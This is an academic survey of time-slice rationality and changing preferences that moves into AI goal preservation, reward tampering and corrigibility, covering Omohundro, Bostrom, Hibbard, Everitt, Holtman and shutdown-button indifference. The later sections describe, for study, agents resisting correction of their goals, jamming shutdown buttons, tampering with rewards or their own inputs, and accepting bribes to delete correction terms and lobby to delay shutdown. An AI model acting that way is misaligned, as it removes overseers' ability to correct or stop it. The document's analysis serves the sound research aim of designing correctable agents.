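In 2015 Hedden and the philosopher Sarah Moss defended a more general view called time-slice rationality, where a time-slice is a person at one moment. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, quotes the two claims that make up Hedden's version. The first is that every requirement of rationality concerns how someone should be at a single time, and the second is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

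On this view, people can still care about their later selves and keep to old plans if they now want to. The view excludes irreducible requirements across time, which *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines as requirements that a person can violate without violating any that apply at a single time. "Don't change your ultimate aims" would be an example. The nobleman violates it by becoming conservative, though his preferences may be consistent on every day of his life. Time-slice rationality is therefore close to the later claim that abandoning a goal is never instrumentally irrational.

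Hedden argues that the theory of rationality should guide people, and that they can be guided only by what they believe and want when they choose. Suppose two people have the same beliefs and desires today, but one of them made a plan yesterday and has forgotten it. It seems unfair to call her irrational for doing what the other does. The view also requires changes to the theory of belief. Under the usual rule, you start from your earlier degrees of belief and adjust them to new evidence. *Time-slice rationality* (2015) replaces this with a rule about what your present evidence supports, which is meant to serve the same purpose.

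Critics reply that much of what rational people do takes time. A review of *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of earning a degree, which requires choosing a subject and sticking with it through the courses. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one requirement across time, which is to fill in the details of a partial plan. For example, if you have decided to spend August in Italy, you should at some point decide how to get there.

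Podgorski (2016) argues in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that requirements across time govern processes, and that Hedden's objections don't apply to such requirements. Reasoning, for example, can go wrong as it unfolds. Hedden responded that he could accept requirements on reasoning if they derived from requirements that apply at a single time. Reasoning would then count as rational because it tends to produce better attitudes.

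These replies make it doubtful that a theory can be complete without accounting for how one moment leads to the next. But they are about people who still have the goal, or are still thinking a question through. None of them gives the older nobleman a reason to carry out a plan he no longer wants to succeed.

### Averaging over past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) began with his own decision about whether to adopt a child. He expected that becoming a parent might change what he valued, and he didn't see why either his present or his later values alone should settle the matter. He proposed that a person should decide as a "corporate entity" made up of different selves.

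Let s be a complete description of how things might go, including the utility function the person has at each time. Let U_i(s) be the value that the self at time i gives to that history. The combined utility is the weighted average

U(s) = sum over i of α_i · U_i(s)

where the weights α_i lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The weights may be different in different histories. The value of an option a is then

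V(a) = sum over s of P(s if a) · U(s)

P stands for the person's present degrees of belief. Pettigrew averages utilities but not beliefs, because all the selves want their beliefs to be true and the present self can already use whatever evidence she has. The selves share no such aim for their values.

If the present self has all the weight, the formula gives Schwarz's version of current-utility evaluation. If all selves have equal weight, it resembles future-utility evaluation, except that past selves also count and each self judges the whole history rather than only its own moment.

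One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She now prefers conservation, but police training would change her values to suit the job. Suppose she has just two selves, present and later. Her present self assigns police work a value of 2 and conservation work a value of 6. If she joins the police, her later self will assign police work a value of 18. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same, so both selves will value conservation work at 6.

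Let α be the weight given to the later police officer. Joining the police is worth (1 − α) · 2 + α · 18, or 2 + 16α, and conservation is worth 6, so Aneri should join the police if α is more than 1/4. For example, the police job is worth 5.2 when α = 0.2 and 6.8 when α = 0.3.

As with Ines's wall, the answer depends on how the two selves' numbers are scaled. If the police officer's numbers are halved, α has to be more than 4/7. The zero–one rule instead sets the scale by giving every self's best outcome 1 and its worst outcome 0. Conservation then scores 1 and the police job scores α, so Aneri should choose conservation unless the later police officer gets all the weight. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to ways of comparing selves, partly in response to the philosopher R. A. Briggs, who doubts that such comparisons are possible.

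Hild raised a different objection to such averages, which Pettigrew illustrates with two friends. Maura and Noni both assign staying at home a utility of 0, and the only film showing is either a biopic or a political drama. Maura assigns the biopic 3 and the drama −5, and is 75 per cent sure that the film is the biopic. Noni's utilities and probabilities are the other way round. Each has an expected utility of 1 for going, so they should go if we average their expected utilities. But if we average their utilities for each film first, both films get −1, so the friends should stay at home. The same conflict can arise for one person if her later self will hold beliefs that she doesn't trust now. Pettigrew admits that the result of applying his rule can depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes, though he thinks he can solve this problem.

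### Setting the weights

Giving all of a person's selves equal weight is simple, but it favours adapting one's values to one's surroundings. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either campaign for a small improvement or learn to approve of the society as it is. If she campaigns, her past, present and future selves each value the result at 3. If she adapts, her past and present selves value the result at 2 and her future self values it at 6. With equal weights, adapting has an average value of 10/3 and campaigning has an average of 3, so adapting ranks higher. Pettigrew calls such conclusions monstrous.

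He therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to the agent's present values, at least on the matters that the decision affects. Fernando, another of his characters, can make a binding arrangement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but after he retires he will want his children to have the money. The retired Fernando gets little weight because his values are so different, so the present Fernando signs the arrangement.

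Pettigrew adds that the more intensely the retired Fernando wants the money for his children, the further his values are from the present ones and the less weight he gets. This is supposed to stop him winning just by having extreme preferences, but it works only if the weight falls quickly enough. If the strength of his preference doubles and his weight drops by only a quarter, he has more influence than before.

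The selfish young man would also give little weight to his kinder later self. One could exclude selves with unacceptable values, as Pettigrew considers doing, but that requires a judgement about which values are acceptable. Weighting selves by their closeness to the present self also gives the present self a special role, although the average was supposed to avoid relying on present values alone. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a similar circularity in theories of well-being. If your preferences depend on which of two lives you choose, you can't use them to decide between those lives without first deciding which preferences count.

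Later approval of a choice doesn't settle the matter either. Pettigrew describes a woman, Deborah, who has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, the virus will probably give the child cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk will have gone. If she doesn't wait, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait, but her later gladness is hardly a good reason not to wait. In later work Pettigrew discusses nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

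His own rule can even recommend an option when every possible later self would prefer the alternative. Suppose you are equally keen on two novels. After reading the first, you would rate the first 8 and the second 9. After reading the second, you would rate the first 2 and the second 3. Whichever you read, you would then prefer to have read the second. But if the two later selves have equal weight, the rule recommends the first, because it uses each later self's value only for the history in which that self exists, and so compares the 8 with the 3.

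### What a sure loss proves

In Pettigrew's scheme, Aneri's preferences can change just because time passes. If she always gives extra weight to her present self, a different self gets the extra weight each year. A standard argument against changing preferences then applies to her.

Suppose a friend offers a woman a free ticket to *In the Heights* or a ticket to *Hamilton* for £5. In the morning she prefers *Hamilton* and pays. By the afternoon she prefers *In the Heights* and pays another £5 to swap. She ends up with the ticket she could have had for free, but is £10 poorer. If she had foreseen the swap, she would have taken the free ticket. But foresight doesn't always help, since the nobleman can foresee his right-wing gift and still lose the whole $100,000.

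Many philosophers and economists take such losses as proof that the preferences are irrational. The argument seems convincing when someone's preferences run in a circle at a single time. If she prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple, she will pay 10 cents for each of three trades and end up with what she started with, minus 30 cents. Hedden agrees that these preferences are irrational, but because at least one of them lacks a good reason, rather than because she loses money. She can't have more reason to want each pie than the next all the way round the circle.

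The nobleman's preferences are not circular at 20 or at 60, so any criticism has to be of what he did. Each gift was the better choice when he made it, so the fault would have to lie in making both. Hedden replies that a person's options at any moment are only the decisions he can make at that moment. At 20 the man could decide about both gifts, but if he had no power over his later self, that decision could not have prevented the second gift. At 60 the first gift was already settled, so he never had the option of making neither.

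Both selves agree about the loss. The theatre-goer would prefer the free ticket to the same ticket at £10, in the morning and in the afternoon, so nobody has to decide which self is right. Two prisoners who betray each other also agree that they would be better off if neither had. People usually conclude that two agents failed to coordinate, rather than that either prisoner was irrational or that the pair is a single irrational agent. Likewise, the loss proves a fault in the nobleman only if the man at 20 and the man at 60 count as one agent who made both decisions. Resolute choice depends on this view, which defenders of time-slice rationality reject.

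Pettigrew also denies that the loss shows irrationality, but for a different reason. Someone who always preferred *In the Heights* would avoid paying twice. But if she could choose only in the morning, she would pick a ticket that the actual theatre-goer likes less at that time. No fixed set of preferences does better than the actual theatre-goer's changing ones in every situation, judged by both her morning and her afternoon preferences.

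He contrasts this with degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability, which can also lead someone to accept bets that guarantee a loss. For any such beliefs there are alternatives that do better on average over all the bets the person might face, however the world turns out. The proof uses one fixed utility function to score the results, and there is no such function when the utility function itself changes.

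Samuel Fullhart argues more generally that a theory can lead people to outcomes that are bad by its own standards and still be consistent and able to guide action. If he is right, even a predictable loss isn't enough to refute a theory that permits it. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses time-slice rationality to question whether time consistency is a requirement. He describes time-slice rationality as a view about what counts as winning, so pointing to the money an agent has lost over the years doesn't refute it.

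The loss still gives people a practical reason to bind themselves when they can. But if the nobleman could bind himself at 20, he would make the left-wing gift and rule out the right-wing one, rather than make no gifts, because he wants that most at that age. He would avoid the waste, but his older self would lose $50,000 to a cause he opposes.

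## 2007 to 2016: proofs about when an agent keeps its utility function

A program that can edit its own code could set its own future preferences. In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a program, which he called a Gödel machine. At every step it may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, as calculated with its current utility function. Schmidhuber concluded that it would replace that function only if it could prove the change useful according to the old one.

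### Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost every sufficiently capable system would protect its utility function, whatever its goals or design. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would then work against everything it used to want. An agent that foresees this will judge the change by its current goals and refuse.

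Omohundro expected agents to take great care when changing their own code, because such a change affects everything they do afterwards. He thought they would also want to write their goals down clearly. A programmer may have left the goal implicit in some algorithm, and later versions of the agent, which will keep rewriting that code, can serve the present goal only if they can tell what it is. Omohundro saw little point in forbidding agents to edit themselves, because an agent designed to find such editing repellent could build a second program to run the improved code for it.

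Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the same tendency "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to promote its present goals next year if it still has them then, so it has a reason to protect them now. This applies only to terminal values, because an agent will drop a method as soon as it learns that the method no longer works. Bostrom thought that for software, preserving goals could be more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself exactly may lose little when one copy stops running, as long as another copy pursues the same goal.

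The argument assumes that the agent can predict that a self with different goals will act differently, and that it can judge those actions by its current goals. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom proved anything about agents that lack either ability.

### When an agent would change its own goals

Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed exceptions, such as an agent whose utility function refers to itself. Omohundro's example is an agent that wants the utility function stored inside it to have the value zero for as long as possible, which it can achieve by replacing that function with one that is always zero. He thought nobody would want to build such an agent. Bostrom's example is someone who wants to become the kind of person who is moved by compassion.

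Storing part of a utility function can also lose more value than it adds. Suppose storing one clause lowers utility by 1 unit, and the clause matters only in a situation that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising, where it would raise utility by 100 units. The clause then adds 0.1 units on average, so the agent does better to delete it.

The exception that Omohundro found most interesting came from Carl Shulman and concerns threats. Suppose an agent has 10 clips and a thief can take 6. If the agent punished the thief, it would lose 2 more clips and the thief would lose 8. An agent that wants only clips won't punish a theft, because it would end up with 2 clips instead of 4, and a thief who knows this will steal. If the agent visibly adds a desire for revenge to its utility function, the thief stays away and the agent keeps all 10. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018)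 gives a more cooperative example, in which an agent makes itself want to honour contracts so that others will deal with it. Bostrom adds that other people may simply care what goals an agent has, which can give the agent a reason to change them.

Bostrom discusses two stranger cases in footnotes. An agent that revises its basic picture of the world may have to translate its goal into new terms. An agent that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose might adopt a goal of helping them, since this would suggest that they are doing the same. Bostrom points out that it could get the same result by acting as if it had that goal.

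People change their values without any of this calculation. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, though she doesn't particularly like children now. Bostrom suggests that she may already want to become someone who cares in this way, or may want the life of a parent and accept the change as part of it.

The agent that deletes a clause and the agent that acquires a taste for revenge are exceptions to the rule that agents keep their utility functions. Each still evaluates the change by its current utility function, and makes it because it scores well.

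### Hibbard's existence result

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring began to treat the question mathematically in 2011. Their agent can change its own program, though not the hardware that runs it, and at each step it installs the program with the highest value. Their companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also lets the environment read and write the agent's program, and gives agents a "delusion box" that replaces what they observe with whatever they would like to observe. Ring and Orseau argued that agents seeking rewards, a goal or correct predictions would use the box, but that an agent seeking knowledge would not.

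Suppose the box would give the reward-seeking agent a reward of 1 at every step, and the agent averages 0.5 without it. If P is the probability that the box exists, using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most 0.5P + (1 − P). When P is 0.9, using the box is worth at least 0.9 and not using it is worth at most 0.55. The agent can explore until it is sure enough that the box exists, and then it uses the box.

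This agent keeps its utility function and falsifies its own sensory input. Omohundro had used a chess robot to draw a similar contrast. If the robot's utility is the number in a register that counts wins, it can raise the number without playing, but if its utility depends on actually winning games, it has no reason to change the register.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed that an agent should learn a model of its environment and calculate utility from the model, not directly from its observations. In one example, an agent receives a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses a value that usually stays the same for four steps. It scores 0.875 on average if it watches the value and 0.5 if it hides the value from itself, so it does not tamper with its senses. That raised the question of whether such an agent might rewrite its utility function so that being deceived no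 longer lowered its utility.

To answer it, Hibbard defined a policy as a rule that takes the history so far, h, and selects both an action, a', and the policy to use next, π'. The value of a policy is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π', ha')

where v(π', ha') is an average over what the agent might observe after taking a'. The same function u scores every step, whatever policy the agent installs. The agent's own policy, π*, always selects the action and next policy with the highest value. Hibbard proved that π* always selects itself.

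The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history the agent would do strictly better by installing another policy, π'. Then for at least one possible next observation, π' must lead to something better than π* would. But after that observation π* selects the best available action and next policy, so π' cannot lead to anything better.

Hibbard assumed that γ is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He thought it reasonable that an agent wouldn't go to the trouble of changing for no gain. But the last assumption stops the agent from switching between policies that tie, so, as Everitt and colleagues point out, Hibbard proved only that one of the best policies never modifies itself. His proof doesn't cover the others, and a designer who wants a guarantee needs to know that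 all the best policies are safe.

### Three ways to value a change

Everitt and colleagues proved such a result. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function the agent will use at the next step. An agent keeps its utility function by selecting the one it already has. In a second version, the agent selects its next policy directly. The two versions are nearly equivalent, because any ordinary policy is optimal under a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action follows that policy and 0 when it doesn't.

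The agent can install any available function or policy at any step, without penalty. This assumption deliberately gives it more opportunities than real agents have, because if an agent refrains from changing itself when every change is open to it, removing some options won't make it less safe.

The researchers measure performance by the expected total of u_1, the utility function the agent starts with, and assume that u_1 captures what its designers want. They then compare three ways in which an agent at step t could value its options. Let h_k be what has happened in the world up to and including step k:

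- Hedonistic: E_plan[sum over k from t of γ^(k−t) · u_(k+1)(h_k)]
- Ignorant: E_plan[sum over k from t of γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k)]
- Realistic: E_actual[sum over k from t of γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k)]

E_plan is the expected value if the policy the agent is now considering keeps choosing its actions, even after the agent installs a different one. E_actual is the expected value if the policy installed at the time chooses each action. The hedonistic and ignorant formulas use different utility functions, while the ignorant and realistic formulas differ in their prediction of which policy will choose the agent's actions.

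| Agent | Scores the future by | Predicts later actions from | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later utility functions | The policy it is considering | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | The policy it is considering | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policies it will really have | Avoids harmful changes |

### Clips and cakes

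Suppose an agent wants clips and makes 10 a day. It has three days left. Someone offers it a change that will let it make 12 clips today, but from tomorrow it will want cakes and bake 10 of them a day. Leaving out discounting, the agent could judge the offer in these ways:

| Way of judging | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 12 + 0 + 0 = 12 |
| By each day's own utility | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 12 + 10 + 10 = 32 |
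| Ignorant | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 12 + 10 + 10 = 32 |
| Today only | 10 | 12 |

Only the realistic agent refuses the change. The ignorant agent expects 32 clips because it assumes it will keep making clips afterwards. It gets 12 clips and 20 cakes, so accepting the change was a bad mistake by its own standard.

An agent that judges each day by that day's utility also reaches 32, but it correctly predicts that it will bake cakes, and it counts them because it will want them by then. Its total depends on treating a cake as equal to a clip. If a cake counted for half as much, accepting would be worth 22 and the agent would refuse. The hedonistic formula differs slightly because it scores today with the function that the agent selects today. The 12 clips are worth nothing by that function, so the change would total only 20.

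The agent that looks no further than today accepts the change, even if it predicts the effects perfectly and judges them by its present utility function, because it won't start making cakes instead of clips until after today. Discounting has a similar effect, since an agent protects its goals only to the extent that it cares about what happens later. With geometric weights, the realistic agent compares 10 + 10γ + 10γ² with 12, and accepts the change if γ is below about 0.17.

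### What the theorems establish

A hedonistic agent can get the highest possible total, 1/(1−γ), by installing a utility function that gives 1 to everything. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always an optimal policy for such an agent. They imagine a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug lets it send a command that resets its utility function to 1 in every position, so it sends the command and then gets the same utility however it plays.

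The same result holds even if the hedonistic agent correctly predicts what its later selves will do, because their behaviour can't lower a total that is already as high as possible. Such an agent might not care whether anyone switched it off, or it might want to keep existing so that it can enjoy its perfect score. The researchers worry most about the second case, because the agent could be hard to stop. They leave open when each would happen.

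For ignorant agents, the theorem shows that two policies have the same value if they take the same actions in the world, even if they make different changes to the agent. An ignorant agent expects its later actions to be the same either way, so it is indifferent to modifying itself. A robot on Mars might drive into a rock and damage its own computer because it considered only what the collision would do to the rock. The agent in the clips example accepts the change because it comes with two extra clips.

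The theorem about realistic agents states that if the first policy is best by the realistic formula, every policy that the agent later installs will also act in the best way by u_1. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. Some best policy never modifies itself and ignores earlier modifications. The best value obtainable from any point therefore depends only on what has happened in the world.
2. The agent starts with π_1, which is best by assumption.
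3. Suppose the agent has reached step t and still selects the best combination of an action and a next policy. Suppose also that this next policy would respond worse than π_1 to something the agent might observe.
4. The agent gives every possible observation some probability. It would therefore have expected strictly more from taking the same action and installing π_1.
5. The combination was then not the best one, which contradicts step 3. So the next policy must also act in the best way, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

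Unlike Hibbard's proof, this one allows the agent to break ties in any way. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that leave its behaviour equally good. Designers don't need to add a self-modification penalty to the utility function, and such a penalty could rule out useful changes along with harmful ones.

Everitt and colleagues call it nearly a tautology that realistic agents perform well, since the realistic formula is the expected total of u_1, which is also their measure of performance. More usefully, they show that Omohundro's argument needs an agent that both foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility. An agent that judges by its current utility but can't foresee the effects may damage itself, and one that foresees them but judges by its later utility will seek the change. The theorem doesn't show that a rational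 agent has to judge by its current utility, a claim philosophers have since disputed.

### What the theorem leaves out

The agent in the theorem knows exactly what each modification will do, but the robot that hits a rock would first have to learn that the collision might change its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues name the agent's exact knowledge as the next assumption to relax.

Their agent's beliefs are also independent of modifications, meaning it expects what happens next in the world to depend on its actions there and not on its changes to itself. This excludes the thief who inspects an agent's goals before deciding whether to steal, and partners who deal only with agents that want to keep their word. The utility functions are independent of modifications too, so the agent can't want to become compassionate. Storing a utility function uses no resources in the model, so the agent has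 no reason to delete part of it either. These assumptions remove the main exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom allowed.

The clips example breaks the assumption about beliefs, since the agent gets the two extra clips only if it accepts the change. Without the extra clips, the agent could do the same work today and keep its goal, so it would never gain by giving the goal up. With them, its decision depends on how many it is offered. Even the realistic agent would accept a change that let it make 31 clips today, because 31 is more than 30.

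The guarantee also covers only histories that the agent can reach by acting as it does. An agent that will never open a certain door may install a policy that would behave absurdly on the other side, because this doesn't affect the expected value. A designer who expects someone else to push the agent through the door therefore can't rely on the theorem.

The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent interfering with what it observes. The chess program might keep its utility function but alter the game to report a win. Everitt and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, and they don't consider anyone else changing the agent.

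Keeping the original utility function can be harmful. If the designers made a mistake in u_1, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to learn better values by changing u_1 over time, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning. It may also remove the random exploration its designers added to help it discover how the world works, because each random action lowers its expected utility. Since 2015, researchers have looked for agent designs that would accept correction.

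### Rewriting one's own discount function

Hibbard concluded from his proposition that an agent "will not choose to modify its utility function or temporal discount". The proposition assumes geometric weights, and the claim about discounting holds for those but fails for other sliding weights. The derivation that follows uses the definitions already given and is not a theorem from any of these papers.

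Let d(t) be the weight that an agent gives today to a reward t days from now, and let u_t be the stage utility on day t. By today's weights, the whole future is worth

W = expected value of the sum over t of d(t) · u_t

The agent can foresee what its later selves will do, and it can rewrite its discount function at no cost.

1. If it changes nothing, its weights slide. On day k it will give day t the weight d(t − k), and it may then prefer something other than today's best plan. The result can't have a higher W than that plan, and it may have a lower one.
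2. The agent could instead rewrite its discount function so that on day k it still gives day t the weight d(t). Each later self would then rank the remaining options just as the agent ranks them today, and would carry out today's best plan.
3. The rewrite therefore never lowers W, and it raises W whenever the later selves would otherwise have switched to a plan that is worse by today's weights.

Ines planned to wait for 110 on day 31 but took 100 on day 30, because her hyperbolic weights shifted as the current day changed. An agent that could fix the same weights to calendar dates on day 0 would wait for the 110. By its day 0 weights, waiting is worth 0.21 more than taking the 100, so it would give up as much as 0.21 units of reward on day 0 to be able to fix them.

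With geometric weights there is nothing to gain, because the rewrite only rescales each day's weights.

A hyperbolic agent that rewrites its discount weights stays impatient today and makes its later selves patient, which is exactly what it now prefers. It does not become a geometric agent. Once the weights are fixed to dates, they are consistent, so the agent has no reason to rewrite them again.

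The outcome also depends on when the agent becomes able to rewrite itself. If this happens on day 25, the agent values the 100 at 16.7 and the 110 at 15.7, so fixing those weights would make it take the 100. A naive agent wouldn't see any point in a rewrite on either day, because it expects its later selves to follow the plan anyway. Like an ignorant agent, it wrongly assumes that its present way of choosing will continue.

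Hibbard's proof is unaffected because he replaced the general discount function with a constant γ before starting it. But the framework he started from allows many kinds of sliding weights. Orseau and Ring's reward-seeking agent counts all rewards equally up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores the rest. Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which kept postponing a reward of 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, has the same kind of horizon. If it could foresee the delay, it could fix its weights at 1 for the first two steps and 0 for all later ones, and it would then collect 2/3 at the second step.

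An agent that evaluates futures with its current utility function therefore protects its present ranking of them, but not every part of the mechanism that produces its choices. Here the agent keeps its stage utilities but changes the rule that would have given it new weights each day. The problem doesn't arise for Everitt and colleagues because they use one constant γ throughout.

### Simulations in which preservation fails

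Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, also leaves out changes to the discount factor. But he includes outside forces that can change an agent's reward function, and environments that reward the agent for changing that function. He simulated a realistic agent in charge of a car factory. At each step it can build 10 petrol cars, worth 2 each, or 10 electric cars, worth 1 each. After six steps, people press a button to stop petrol production, and from then on every petrol car counts as −2. A correction term in the reward function makes the agent indifferent to when they press the button, so it doesn't put effort into lobbying for a delay.

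The agent predicts its simulated world perfectly, so the simulations show what the definitions imply in particular cases, not how a system that learns from experience would behave.

In one set of simulated runs, the agent could change its own reward function at step 3 and still build as many cars as usual. Changing the value of an electric car before the button press from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 made no difference to its choices, because petrol cars were still worth more, so accepting and refusing the change were equally good. When the new value was 2 or more, the agent refused. Its reward function can therefore drift, as long as the agent expects the new one to lead to the same actions.

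Such drift can do harm if the agent's forecasts are wrong. Suppose a breakdown cut petrol production to 7 cars a step. If the agent valued an electric car at 1, petrol would still be the better choice, by 14 to 10. At 1.5, electric would be better, by 15 to 14. An agent that had foreseen any chance of this breakdown before the button press would have refused the change, but one that had overlooked it might have accepted.

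Holtman then added two animals. One, the Unstoppable Weasel, gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring, which scrambles the reward function. Because the agent can't stop the weasel, its preference for preserving the function has no effect.

The Bribal Cat appears just before step 3 and offers the agent ready-made petrol cars if it will delete the correction term. The agent refused offers of up to 4 cars and accepted an offer of 6. Its new reward function favoured a later button press, and it spent several steps lobbying for a delay. As in the clips example, the agent judged the change by its current reward function and found the bribe large enough.

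The Cat could affect the agent's behaviour before making its offer, because the agent foresaw the offer and knew that it would accept. In some runs the agent used the first two steps to lobby for an earlier button press, so that its altered successor would start in a position where its actions scored better by the original utility function. An observer who saw only those two steps would have trouble explaining them, since the original agent had no interest in when people pressed the button.

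Holtman made the agent more resistant to bribes by subtracting 10,000 from its reward whenever its reward function changed. A petrol car is worth 2, so the penalty equals 5,000 cars. In the simulations, the lowest bribe the agent accepted rose from 6 cars to 5,006.

A large penalty has its own drawbacks. In a more realistic world, the agent might divert much of its production into guarding its reward function against very unlikely dangers, such as a giant meteorite. It would also be easier to blackmail. Suppose someone threatens to alter its reward function unless it hands over 2 cars. The cars are worth 4, so with a penalty of 10,000 the agent does better to hand them over if it thinks the threat has more than about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being real.

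## From 2015: objectives under which an agent accepts a change of goal

An agent that protects its utility function also protects any mistakes its designers made in it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether an agent could instead have no reason to resist correction. They rejected simply adding penalties for deceiving the programmers or disabling an off switch. An agent that would gain from deceiving people would have a reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover, and they thought it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail.

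"Corrigibility" (2015) studies the crudest form of correction, a button that tells the agent to shut down. The agent should stop when someone presses the button, and should do nothing to prevent or cause the press. It should build other agents only if they also obey the button, and should otherwise do its normal work.

Suppose an agent can make 10 clips a day for two days. On the first evening there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button, and if they do, the agent makes nothing on the second day. The agent can prevent this by jamming the button, but it then makes 2 fewer clips on the first day. It makes 10 + 5 = 15 clips on average if it leaves the button alone and 8 + 10 = 18 if it jams it, so an agent that wants only clips jams the button.

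### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A capable AI would take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

One option is to give every history that ends in shutdown a fixed value, c. In the factory, leaving the button alone is then worth 10 + c/2. The agent does better to jam the button if c is below 16, and to press it itself if c is above 20, so it leaves the button alone only if c is between 16 and 20. If jamming loses the agent 0.1 clips instead of 2, the range shrinks to between 19.8 and 20. The right value of c also changes whenever the agent's prospects change.

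Soares and colleagues therefore let the compensation depend on the agent's first action, a1:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a1) if somebody does

f(a1) = E[U_N if nobody presses, given a1] − E[U_S if somebody does, given a1]

U_N is the agent's normal utility function and U_S is one that rewards shutting down. The term f is the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on, minus what it would expect to get from U_S. Suppose U_S is 1 if the agent shuts down after a press and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent leaves the button alone, f is 20 − 1 = 19, so it gets 20 whether or not anyone presses. If it jams the button, it gets 18, so it leaves the button alone. After a press, shutting down is worth 1 + 19 = 20 and carrying on is worth 0 + 19 = 19, so it shuts down.

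The agent still judges the future by its present utility function, but that function now values a history in which the button is pressed as highly as the agent expected to value one in which it isn't. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent won't give up any normal utility just to change the chance of a press, and that until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that is sure nobody will. The proofs cover a model with two actions and one observation between them, and the paper includes no experiments.

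Acting as if nobody will press the button has bad effects. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and including code that stops the machines after a press would mean making 0.01 fewer clips. Without that code, a press would leave the machines running, and U_S would be −999 instead of 1. With the code, the agent gets 19.99 whether or not anyone presses the button. Without it, f rises to 1,019 to make up for the damage and the agent gets 20, so it leaves the code out. The same reasoning applies to any successor it builds, so the agent won't give up anything to make a successor obey the button.

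The agent may also want someone to press the button after bad news. In another example from *Corrigibility*, a coin toss gives the agent 10 on heads and nothing on tails, so its expected value is 5 if it only watches. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the button on tails, and it does so because it then gets 10 either way. The button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and the compensation gives the agent that amount on tails. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do something destructive on tails so that the programmers would press it.

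The agent also plans badly. Suppose it can spend part of the first day making a tool, so that it makes 6 clips that day and 15 the next. If the chance of a press is 90 per cent, making the tool yields 7.5 clips on average, against 11 for working normally. But the agent compares the totals without a press, 21 and 20, and makes the tool.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might deal with the coin, but they saw no easy answer for the machinery. Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids that problem, though it still makes the agent take bad gambles. How the compensation is calculated also matters a good deal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a naive version in which the compensation equals only what the agent would expect once it had reached the state in which the button takes effect. The agent would then take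 the button apart if it could make one more clip from the metal, because avoiding that state would be worth one clip more than reaching it.

Indifference also gives the agent no reason to help people decide whether to press the button. If sending the programmers a warning meant making 0.1 fewer clips, the indifferent agent wouldn't send it. *Human Control* (2023) also requires that an agent keep people informed enough to ask for shutdown when they should, and that shutting down do no harm.

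*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for converting any goal into one under which the agent accepts updates. An agent with the new goal chooses its actions as if it could reject an update request without penalty, but accepts the request when it comes. In the factory example, it also compares 20 with 18 and leaves the button alone. The method is meant to satisfy all the 2015 requirements except the one about successors, which needs an extension.

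### Planning as if no change will come

Programmers may want to change an agent's goal without stopping it. Suppose pressing the button changes the factory agent's goal from making clips to baking cakes, and it bakes 10 cakes on the second day. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues asked when such an agent would interfere with its reward function.

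A standard reinforcement learning agent adds up the rewards it will actually receive, which is future-utility evaluation. Like the hedonistic agent, it therefore has a reason to install a function that rewards everything. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

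An agent that scores every later step with its present reward function no longer has that reason. The realistic agent in the 2016 proofs scores steps this way but expects to bake cakes later, so it counts 15 clips for leaving the button alone and 18 for jamming it, and it jams the button. If an agent instead plans as if it will go on making clips, it counts 20 clips for leaving the button alone, which is more than 18, so it doesn't jam it.

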